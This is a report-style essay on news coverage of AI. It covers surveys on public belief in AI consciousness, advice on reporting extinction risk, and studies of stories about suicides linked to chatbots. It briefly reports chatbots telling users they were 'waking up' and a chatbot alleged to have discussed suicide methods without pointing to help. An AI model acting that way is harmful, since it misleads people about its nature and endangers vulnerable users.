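In August 2025, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and ten of the capacities. The companion video again raised ratings, with no clear sign that its effect had changed (p = .18). Across all groups, ratings of the same cognitive capacities were lower than nine months earlier (5.22 compared with 5.58), while ratings of emotional capacities barely changed.

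The new participants also answered eight factual questions using replies from an invented chatbot. Among those who had watched the companion video, people who had already answered the questions rated cognitive capacities lower than people who had not (5.41 compared with 5.83). Experience of a chatbot might therefore weaken the impression a video leaves. But the result only just reached significance (p = .042), and there was no significant difference across all participants. The researchers had also made half of the replies wrong, and a reliable chatbot might have had the opposite effect.

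### How many people think AI is conscious

The best figures on how public beliefs about AI sentience have changed come from the Sentience Institute, a nonprofit that wants people to extend moral concern to all sentient beings. About 17% of the 1,344 American adults it surveyed in November 2026 thought that some current AIs were sentient, compared with 18% of 1,232 in 2021, before ChatGPT. The share who saw AI as having emotions and feelings rose between 2021 and 2023 but has since returned to its earlier level.

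In another survey, by Colombatto and Fleming, most Americans attributed at least some possibility of consciousness to large language models, according to *AI and Consciousness* (2026). The two results are compatible, because someone who sees a 5% chance of consciousness would count towards that majority but would probably not agree that current AI is sentient. According to the same review, people still attribute far less sentience to AI than to living things.

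Survey answers may also not reflect firm beliefs. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) draws on research into careless answers and expressive ones, which people give to show an attitude rather than report a belief. A journalist could accurately write either that most Americans think AI might be conscious or that only one in six thinks it is, so a useful guideline would be to include the wording of the question.

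It is hard to tell whether news or personal use of chatbots leads people to believe that AI is conscious. Colombatto and Fleming found that people more familiar with AI attributed more consciousness to it. This may be because using chatbots encourages the belief, or because people who already see a mind in chatbots use them more.

The trend in the national share of people who think AI is sentient gives some evidence against a large effect of either chatbot use or news coverage. Pew Research Center found in February 2026 that about half of American adults used chatbots, up from a third in 2024. If using a chatbot made people ten percentage points more likely to think AI is sentient, use by half the population would have raised the national share by five points. Instead, the share fell by one point, with an interval from a fall of about four points to a rise of two. News coverage of AI also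 grew enormously over this period. Chatbot use or news coverage could still have had a substantial effect if something else, such as growing hostility to AI, pushed the share down.

An average can also hide a strong effect on a few people. The reports that led to WhenAISeemsConscious.org came from people's own conversations with chatbots. Scientific American's *If a Chatbot Tells You It Is Conscious, Should You Believe It?* says that a researcher heard from dozens of ChatGPT users in early 2025 whose chatbots had claimed to be "waking up". People who write to researchers are not typical users, but close relationships with chatbots aren't rare. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* found that 27% of American adults who use the internet have significant emotional or social interactions with chatbots. A third of those, or about 9% of adult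 internet users, consider the chatbot a friend.

Nobody seems to have separated the effects of news and chatbot use on belief in AI consciousness. An experiment could do so by randomly assigning people to read different news stories, talk regularly with a chatbot, do both or do neither for a month. So far, published accounts suggest that the firmest believers mostly acquire the belief by talking to chatbots, not by reading the news.

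### Over-attribution and premature dismissal

People who wrongly think a chatbot is conscious may neglect human relationships for it, or spend time and money protecting something that can't suffer. Butlin and Lappas also worry about a bitter conflict between people who demand rights for AI and people who think this neglects human welfare. They add that confused ideas could take decades to correct once they take hold.

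There is less evidence for another of their worries, that believing AI is conscious might make people trust it too much. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* reports strong evidence that people who attribute more consciousness to a chatbot don't take more of its advice, but attributing intelligence to it correlated strongly with taking its advice. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, people who watched the companion video trusted chatbots' answers less than those who watched the tool video. A guideline meant to prevent overreliance should therefore focus on claims about AI's abilities.

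If conscious AI ever exists, the opposite mistake of dismissing its consciousness could be much worse. Companies can copy software cheaply, so they could create very large numbers of suffering beings before anyone recognised that they were suffering. Butlin and Lappas argue that confident dismissals discourage research and regulation by making the subject seem illegitimate. Some bills in American state legislatures would go further and declare that AI systems cannot be conscious.

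Americans are becoming less concerned about how AIs are treated. Between 2021 and 2026, the share who thought sentient AIs would deserve respect fell from 75% to 64%, and support for welfare standards to protect them fell from 59% to 51%. The questions were about AIs that would be sentient by definition, so doubts about whether today's chatbots are sentient should not have affected the answers. Janet Pauketat, who led the survey, thinks people are reacting to sentient AIs "as if they were already here".

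A newspaper that tried only to stop readers from attributing consciousness to AI too readily would be addressing a belief that has not become more common among the general public. But treating every chatbot's claim to be conscious as a serious possibility could make matters worse for people who are already attached to one. The existing guide's position, that current systems are probably not conscious but nobody can be certain, avoids both mistakes and is short enough for a reporter to include in one sentence.

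### What a guide for journalists would probably change

The easiest recommendation to follow in a guide for journalists would be to include a standard line such as "Most experts think today's AI systems are not conscious, but they disagree about whether future ones could be." Adding it takes little work, like adding a helpline number to a story about suicide. Headlines would probably improve less, as with suicide guidelines, because a famous person's claim that a chatbot is conscious attracts readers.

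Even the standard line would spread only if journalists knew about it. The people who have written advice so far are mostly academics, and they lack the newsroom contacts that Australia's Mindframe programme built. Canadian experience suggests that journalists should help write the guide. AP could reach more newsrooms through its stylebook, but its current advice leaves out the experts' uncertainty.

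Advice to companies might change the news more quickly, since health stories, at least, tend to follow press releases. If AI companies followed the principles that Butlin and Lappas propose, journalists would receive more cautious claims without reading a guide. But voluntary principles give a company little reason to be cautious if it wants the attention that a possibly conscious product brings, or if it would rather dismiss the issue to avoid regulation.

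The effect on readers' beliefs about AI itself would probably be too small to detect. Suppose that 20% of what people see about AI presents it as a companion, and that a guideline cuts this to 15%. If the average rating of mental capacities depends on the share of such items, and moving from none to all of them raises it by the 0.36 points in the experiment, the change would be:

(0.20 − 0.15) × 0.36 = 0.018 points

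That is about 0.02 points on a seven-point scale. The calculation assumes that everyone sees the same mix of items, that neutral items replace the companion-style ones, that a news story is as persuasive as the video, and that the effect lasts. Brief stories or fading memories would make the change smaller, while years of repeated exposure might make it larger. A change ten times as large would still be only 0.18 points.

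Ratings in the experiment had a standard deviation of about 0.8. With that much variation, a survey would need roughly 33,000 people before the guideline and another 33,000 afterwards to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.018 points. The Sentience Institute's surveys have between 1,000 and 1,400 respondents.

A guide could do more to change what readers think experts believe, as the statement of consensus did in Cook's climate experiment. A sentence on expert views of AI consciousness might have a similar effect on readers who think experts have ruled it out or consider today's chatbots conscious. The effect would probably be weaker than for climate change, because "probably not, but experts disagree about the future" is harder to remember than "97% agree".

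To test this, researchers could randomly assign people to read the same story about Dawkins and Claude with or without the sentence, then ask them what share of experts think current systems are conscious and what share think future ones could be. They would also need an up-to-date survey of experts for comparison. The sentence would have worked if people who read it gave estimates closer to the survey results on both questions, even if it did not change their minds about Claude.

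## Advice on reporting AI risk

Journalists receive conflicting advice on AI risk. One trainer tells them not to describe AI as a threat to human survival, while an AI safety group helps run workshops on how to report the arrival of human-level systems. Experiments suggest that headlines about catastrophe make people more worried about it but no less worried about present harms. Journalists can already use the suicide guidelines when reporting deaths linked to chatbots, but few stories follow their advice on explaining a death.

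### Warnings against doom and against hype

The most official advice is UNESCO's *Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a handbook for journalism teachers. It discusses how reporters can avoid "painting dystopias or becoming advocates of biased interests" and promotes balanced, realistic coverage. UNESCO wants journalists to scrutinise every source on AI, including academics and regulators as well as companies. Few editors would object, but the advice doesn't help them decide whether a particular warning is realistic.

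The Journalism AI Library's *Reporting on AI*, a discussion card for newsroom workshops, asks how to avoid both hype and panic. One of its contributors, the freelance trainer Olaya Argüeso Pérez, advises journalists not to describe AI as an existential threat and to focus on its possible present harms.

Others think journalists are too kind to the industry. Al Jazeera Journalism Review's *Journalists Should Not Embrace the Artificial Intelligence Hype* warns against optimistic coverage. The Pulitzer Center (2025), which supports journalism, argues that when the media get caught up in hype, the public loses an ally against a powerful industry.

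Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* criticizes predictions of doom instead, citing a 2023 TIME cover with the words "THE END OF HUMANITY". It recommends that journalists tell readers about two communities that shape the discussion of AI risk: the rationality movement, whose members try to reason more accurately, and effective altruism, whose members try to do the most good they can. The BBC similarly told journalists covering climate change to make guests' affiliations clear. But an editor who identifies campaigners' affiliations should also identify people whose employers sell AI.

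Some training treats powerful future AI as a subject journalists should prepare for. *When AGI Arrives, Will Journalists Be Ready?* (2025) describes a day-long workshop in Washington on artificial general intelligence (AGI), hosted by FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. In *Some personal thoughts about working at Tarbell*, a staff member writes that the centre is not an advocacy organisation and often funds reporting its staff disagree with. The staff member also thinks that people who are confident humanity will be safe without the public's involvement should not work there. Tarbell may therefore hold that the subject is important while staying neutral about what stories conclude.

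These recommendations conflict when someone prominent gives a warning. In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A reporter who strictly followed Argüeso Pérez's advice could hardly explain the statement.

Experts disagree about the size of the risk, so a rule against false balance isn't enough to guide reporting on it. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, cite a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The 1,321 researchers who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A journalist could accurately write that at least half of them put the risk at 5% or less,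 or that their average estimate was 16%. Because the first sounds reassuring and the second alarming, a useful guideline would be to report both the median and the mean, along with the date of the survey.

No code of ethics resolves these disagreements. The Objective's *Should journalism have an industry-wide ethics policy for covering artificial intelligence?* (2026) reports that journalists on the AI beat work out their own rules as they go and differ on framing and sources. More advice might not help much if journalists have no time to use it. At a workshop described in Braun and Eckert's *Hype vs. Doom* (2026), German journalists said they mostly learned about AI in their free time and that daily news left little room for analysis. They also said stories often use "AI" for many different technologies, which makes it easier to swing between promising salvation and predicting disaster.

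### How often the news covers each risk

The complaint that doom dominates AI coverage is testable. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, analysed online articles published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to summarise the harms each article described and sort them into seven categories. On a test set of 300 harms, its classifications closely matched the researchers'. They found 12,385 articles that described at least one harm. The table gives, for each country, the share of those articles that covered each of four categories. An article could count in more than one.

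| Country | Economic, social and environmental harm | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% | 19.5% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% | 18.4% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% | 21.9% |
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% | 18.9% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% | 16.4% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% | 15.4% |

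Another category, safety failures and limitations, appeared in 20.0% of the American articles and 21.4% of the Israeli ones, the two highest shares. It includes both the risk of extinction and everyday failures, such as a chatbot with weak safeguards, so these figures overstate coverage of extinction. Overreliance on AI and loss of human agency received the least attention, appearing in 9.3% of all articles.

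*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), by the same researchers, covers 16,312 articles from 27 countries and includes a category for existential risk. That category ranked fifth of six, ahead of only environmental risks, while societal risks ranked first. The two analyses cover the same period and use similar methods, so the second does not independently confirm the first. But an earlier review of 30 studies, which Nieman Lab summarises, also found that news coverage of AI was largely positive and focused on economics.

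Doom stories therefore seem to have been a small part of AI coverage, at least until late 2024. These counts don't measure audience size, so the stories may still have reached many people. The six-country analysis also leaves out most articles behind paywalls. The researchers could download only 17.5% of the articles they had identified.

Telling journalists to focus on present harms wouldn't make their coverage consistent, because they disagree about what those harms are. Allaham and colleagues compared American outlets by political leaning and found that discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 24.9% from left-leaning ones. Right-leaning outlets complained of bias against conservatives, while left-leaning ones reported on mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour. On safety, some right-leaning outlets wrote about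 extinction or losing control of civilisation, while left-leaning ones wrote about guardrails that users could easily break. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations and did not count how common each kind of story was.

### Whether catastrophe distracts from present harms

One argument for leaving out existential risk is that it distracts people from harms AI already causes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Others saw headlines about present problems, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's possible benefits.

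The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* reports that headlines about catastrophe increased fear of catastrophe, though the university's summary doesn't say by how much. Concern about present harms, such as biased decisions and job losses, did not fall and remained much higher than concern about catastrophe, even among people who had just read those headlines.

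This is good evidence against the idea that warnings about extinction make readers worry less about other things. In Hou and colleagues' experiment, a text on the dangers of AI did not clearly change beliefs about humans losing control, but only 97 people read it.

Distraction could also happen in newsrooms or parliaments, which experiments on readers can't detect. Readers can worry about extinction and biased software at the same time, but newspapers have limited space and reporters have limited time. If an editor sends the only AI reporter to cover a speech about superintelligence, nobody may investigate the local council's faulty benefits software. To test for this, researchers would have to track what newsrooms publish over time. The participants also read only headlines, so the experiments can't show what happens after months of ordinary coverage.

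### A public talk at Harvard

A longer and more persuasive presentation also seems to change some people's minds. In March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares talked for 13 minutes, the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and then the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares asked people before and after the event how likely AI was to cause extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both times.

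The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, which makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the researchers used the middle of each range. The median could therefore jump 20 points even if only a few people moved up one range. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people chose the same range both times.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Estimate rose | Unchanged | Estimate fell | Average change |
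|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

The pattern is plausible because people who have already heard an argument have less reason to change their minds when they hear it again. But the fall among experts comes from two people, and the researchers asked about familiarity only after the event. Someone whose opinion had just changed might have felt less knowledgeable and chosen a lower familiarity category.

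The event is weak evidence about the general public or about news. The audience chose to attend a talk based on a book with an alarming title, and their median estimate beforehand was ten times the AI researchers' median in 2023. There was no comparison group, and people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who was also one of the study's two researchers. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if they were less impressed by the talk, the results exaggerate its effect. The talk also held people's attention for an hour, which few news stories do.

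### Campaigners' tests of messages

Campaigners have also tested which AI risks people respond to, but their aim is to get the public to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people for the Seismic Foundation, which wants more public pressure for AI regulation. Messages about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise people, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group.

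This fits the Zurich finding that present harms worry people more. It shows that warnings of extinction are less useful to a campaign, not that they are false or unimportant. The researchers were also arguing for a change of strategy. What people say in a message test may not predict whether they will write to a politician or join a protest.

Trippenbach and colleagues also found that internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero until late August 2025, when news of suicides linked to chatbots spread. The timing suggests that the stories prompted the searches, but this is a single episode. The researchers recommend vivid stories of present harm "regardless of how common they may be", because people judge how often something happens by how easily they can recall an example. This may be good advice for a campaign, but the same tendency gives journalists a reason to tell readers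 how common the harm is, or that nobody knows.

There is little other experimental evidence. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 publications on public attitudes to AI. About 31 used survey experiments, about eight analysed news, and almost none dealt with AGI.

### American opinion in autumn 2026

Most Americans were already worried about AI by autumn 2026. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), the polling centre AP-NORC reported that 64% of US adults held that view, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) cites a September Quinnipiac University poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

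Concern may not have risen much in three years. In July 2023, 70% of US voters in a YouGov poll agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The questions were different, so the two figures don't measure a trend, but the 2023 figure suggests that a large majority of voters took the risk seriously soon after ChatGPT came out. People can also be concerned about AI without treating it as a priority. When Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed five countries in June 2025, people ranked AI below war, climate change, unemployment and other problems.

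Newsroom guidance could not raise the Quinnipiac figure much, even if that were its purpose. If better coverage persuaded one in ten of the remaining 27%, concern would rise by 2.7 percentage points, roughly the margin of error of an ordinary poll. Guidance that made coverage calmer might lower the figure, but many other things also influence concern, including many Americans' own experience of chatbots and politicians' regular arguments about AI.

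Campaigners can also reach the public without journalists. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, had received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One video that the group paid another creator to make with it got 1.6 million, about 200 times as many. Newsroom guidelines don't apply to such videos. View counts are weak evidence of persuasion, but a person who gets most of their information about AI from YouTube may never see the articles that a guideline improves.

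### Deaths linked to chatbots

Guidelines on reporting suicide already cover one kind of AI risk story, in which a chatbot is alleged to have contributed to a suicide. In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT played a part in their son's suicide. DRG News (2025) presented this as the family's allegation and told readers that anyone in the United States who needs help can call or text 988. In Britain and Ireland, people can call Samaritans on 116 123.

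Like the World Health Organization, the American charity AFSP advises against reporting that one event, such as losing a job, caused a suicide. Samaritans' *Media Guidelines for Reporting Suicide* (June 2026) tells journalists not to speculate about a "trigger", because there is usually no single cause. The Samaritans guidelines do not mention AI or chatbots.

Yet Samaritans also campaigns for safer chatbots. Its *Using AI for emotional support* (2026) says that people have taken their own lives "following advice provided by a chatbot". "Following" could mean "after" or "because of", and many readers will assume it means "because of". The charity can reasonably want both safer products and careful reporting, but its guidelines don't tell reporters how to write about a product that may have contributed to a death.

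*Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) examined 71 news articles about 36 cases in which someone had a mental health crisis after using a chatbot. The articles were mostly American and appeared between September 2025 and January 2026. The researchers classed 41% of the headlines as alarmist. A quarter of the articles included a helpline or another source of help, close to the 28% of Toronto suicide stories that did so after the Canadian campaign.

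Reporters usually avoided saying that a chatbot had caused harm, but they rarely gave readers another explanation. Of the 61 articles that the researchers could code for cause, 33 described the chatbot's role as "alleged" and five said it "caused" the harm, but 45 treated the chatbot's behaviour as the main cause. Only four of the 71 articles noted other possible explanations, and more than half did not say whether the person had a history of mental illness.

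These figures count articles, not people, so a case that many outlets covered counts many times. For example, 19 of the 21 articles about minors concerned a death, but those 19 articles may describe only a handful of deaths. The search also relied on Google News, which might favour the most prominent stories.

News coverage of chatbot harms focuses more on deaths than people's own reports do. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 accounts from people who said a chatbot had harmed their own mental health or that of someone they knew. Four described a suicide. That is 4% of the 90 second-hand accounts, the fairer comparison because people can't report their own suicides. Suicide was the outcome in 57% of the news articles that Chung and colleagues could classify. Neither figure measures how often chatbot users come to harm, because the people in the survey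 volunteered and journalists chose which cases to cover.

Journalists still have strong reasons to report these deaths. If a company's product encourages a vulnerable person to harm themselves, the public needs to know, and so do parents deciding what their children may use. RTDNA's *Reporting on Suicide*, written for American broadcasters, points out that less coverage isn't always safer, because communities that don't know about a problem can't respond to it. But even specialists often can't predict which of their patients will die by suicide, and Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* argues that the lawsuits assume we understand suicide much better than we do.

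Reporters can follow the advice against blaming a suicide on a single cause and still scrutinize the company. A company can be at fault for a dangerous product even if other things also contributed to a death. Reporters can describe what the chatbot did, what safeguards it lacked and what the company knew, and still explain that suicide usually has several causes. They can't responsibly say that the person would have lived without the chatbot. This is how a careful reporter would cover a hospital that discharged a suicidal patient too early.

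Deciding whether to quote the conversations is harder. Chat logs or screenshots were the main evidence in 34 of the 61 articles, and they are often the best evidence of what a company's product did. But they can contain details of a suicide method or a person's last messages, and Samaritans advises journalists not to publish suicide notes or similar messages. A reporter could write that the chatbot discussed methods and did not direct the person to a helpline, without quoting the exchange, but readers would then have to trust the reporter's summary.

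Some AI safety advocates want journalists to connect these deaths to wider dangers. *Why Talk to Journalists* praises a CNN article about a suicide for quoting a former OpenAI employee on the race between AI companies. Competition may well lead companies to release products too early, and that is a legitimate subject for a story. But the quote gives readers another reason to blame the company without helping them understand what else was happening in the person's life.

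### What guidance on AI risk would probably change

The earlier cases suggest that journalists would follow some advice on reporting AI risk and ignore much of the rest. It helps to separate recommendations that someone can check by reading an article from those that depend on how likely the editor thinks a catastrophe is.

| Recommendation | Can a reader of the article check it? | Closest earlier evidence | Likely change |
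|---|---|---|---|
| Give a helpline in stories about a death | Yes | More common after guidelines in four countries | Clear improvement |
| Say whose estimate of risk it is, and what it is the probability of | Yes | Press releases with a statement about causation led to more news stories with one | Some improvement, mostly if sources supply the details |
| Mention other factors in a death | Mostly | Simplistic explanations became more common in Toronto and Tamil Nadu | Little or none |
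| Avoid alarmist headlines | Only by judgement | Suicide headlines improved little, if at all | Little or none |
| Avoid both hype and panic | Only by judging disputed probabilities | No close parallel | Hard even to measure |

Newspapers kept printing photographs with suicide stories despite advice against it, even though this is easy to check. The first two recommendations are more likely to be followed because they take a sentence or less and don't make the story less interesting. An editor could also make them part of the house style, and monitoring them would take little effort. In *A Scalable AI-Based System for Evaluating and Enhancing Responsible Media Coverage*, Levi-Belz and Elyoseph (2026) used software to score 120 suicide stories in three languages, and the scores agreed well with those of human experts (0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement). The software also suggests revisions,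 which might help more than a bad score after publication.

Even a successful guideline would affect few of the stories people read. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10% of AI stories mention extinction, that half of those give a probability without saying whose it is, and that a guideline corrects 15% of these. The guideline would then improve 0.75% of AI stories (0.10 × 0.50 × 0.15), too few to noticeably change how worried the public is. Readers of the corrected stories might still get a better idea of what researchers think, as participants did in Cook's climate experiment.

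A deeper problem with advice to avoid both hype and panic is that editors will interpret it differently depending on how likely they think catastrophe is. An editor who puts the chance at one in a thousand will see a front-page warning as panic, while one who puts it at one in five will think it irresponsible to bury the same warning on page twelve. Both can sincerely believe they are following UNESCO's advice to be balanced and realistic, and no one could show from the text of their articles that either is wrong.
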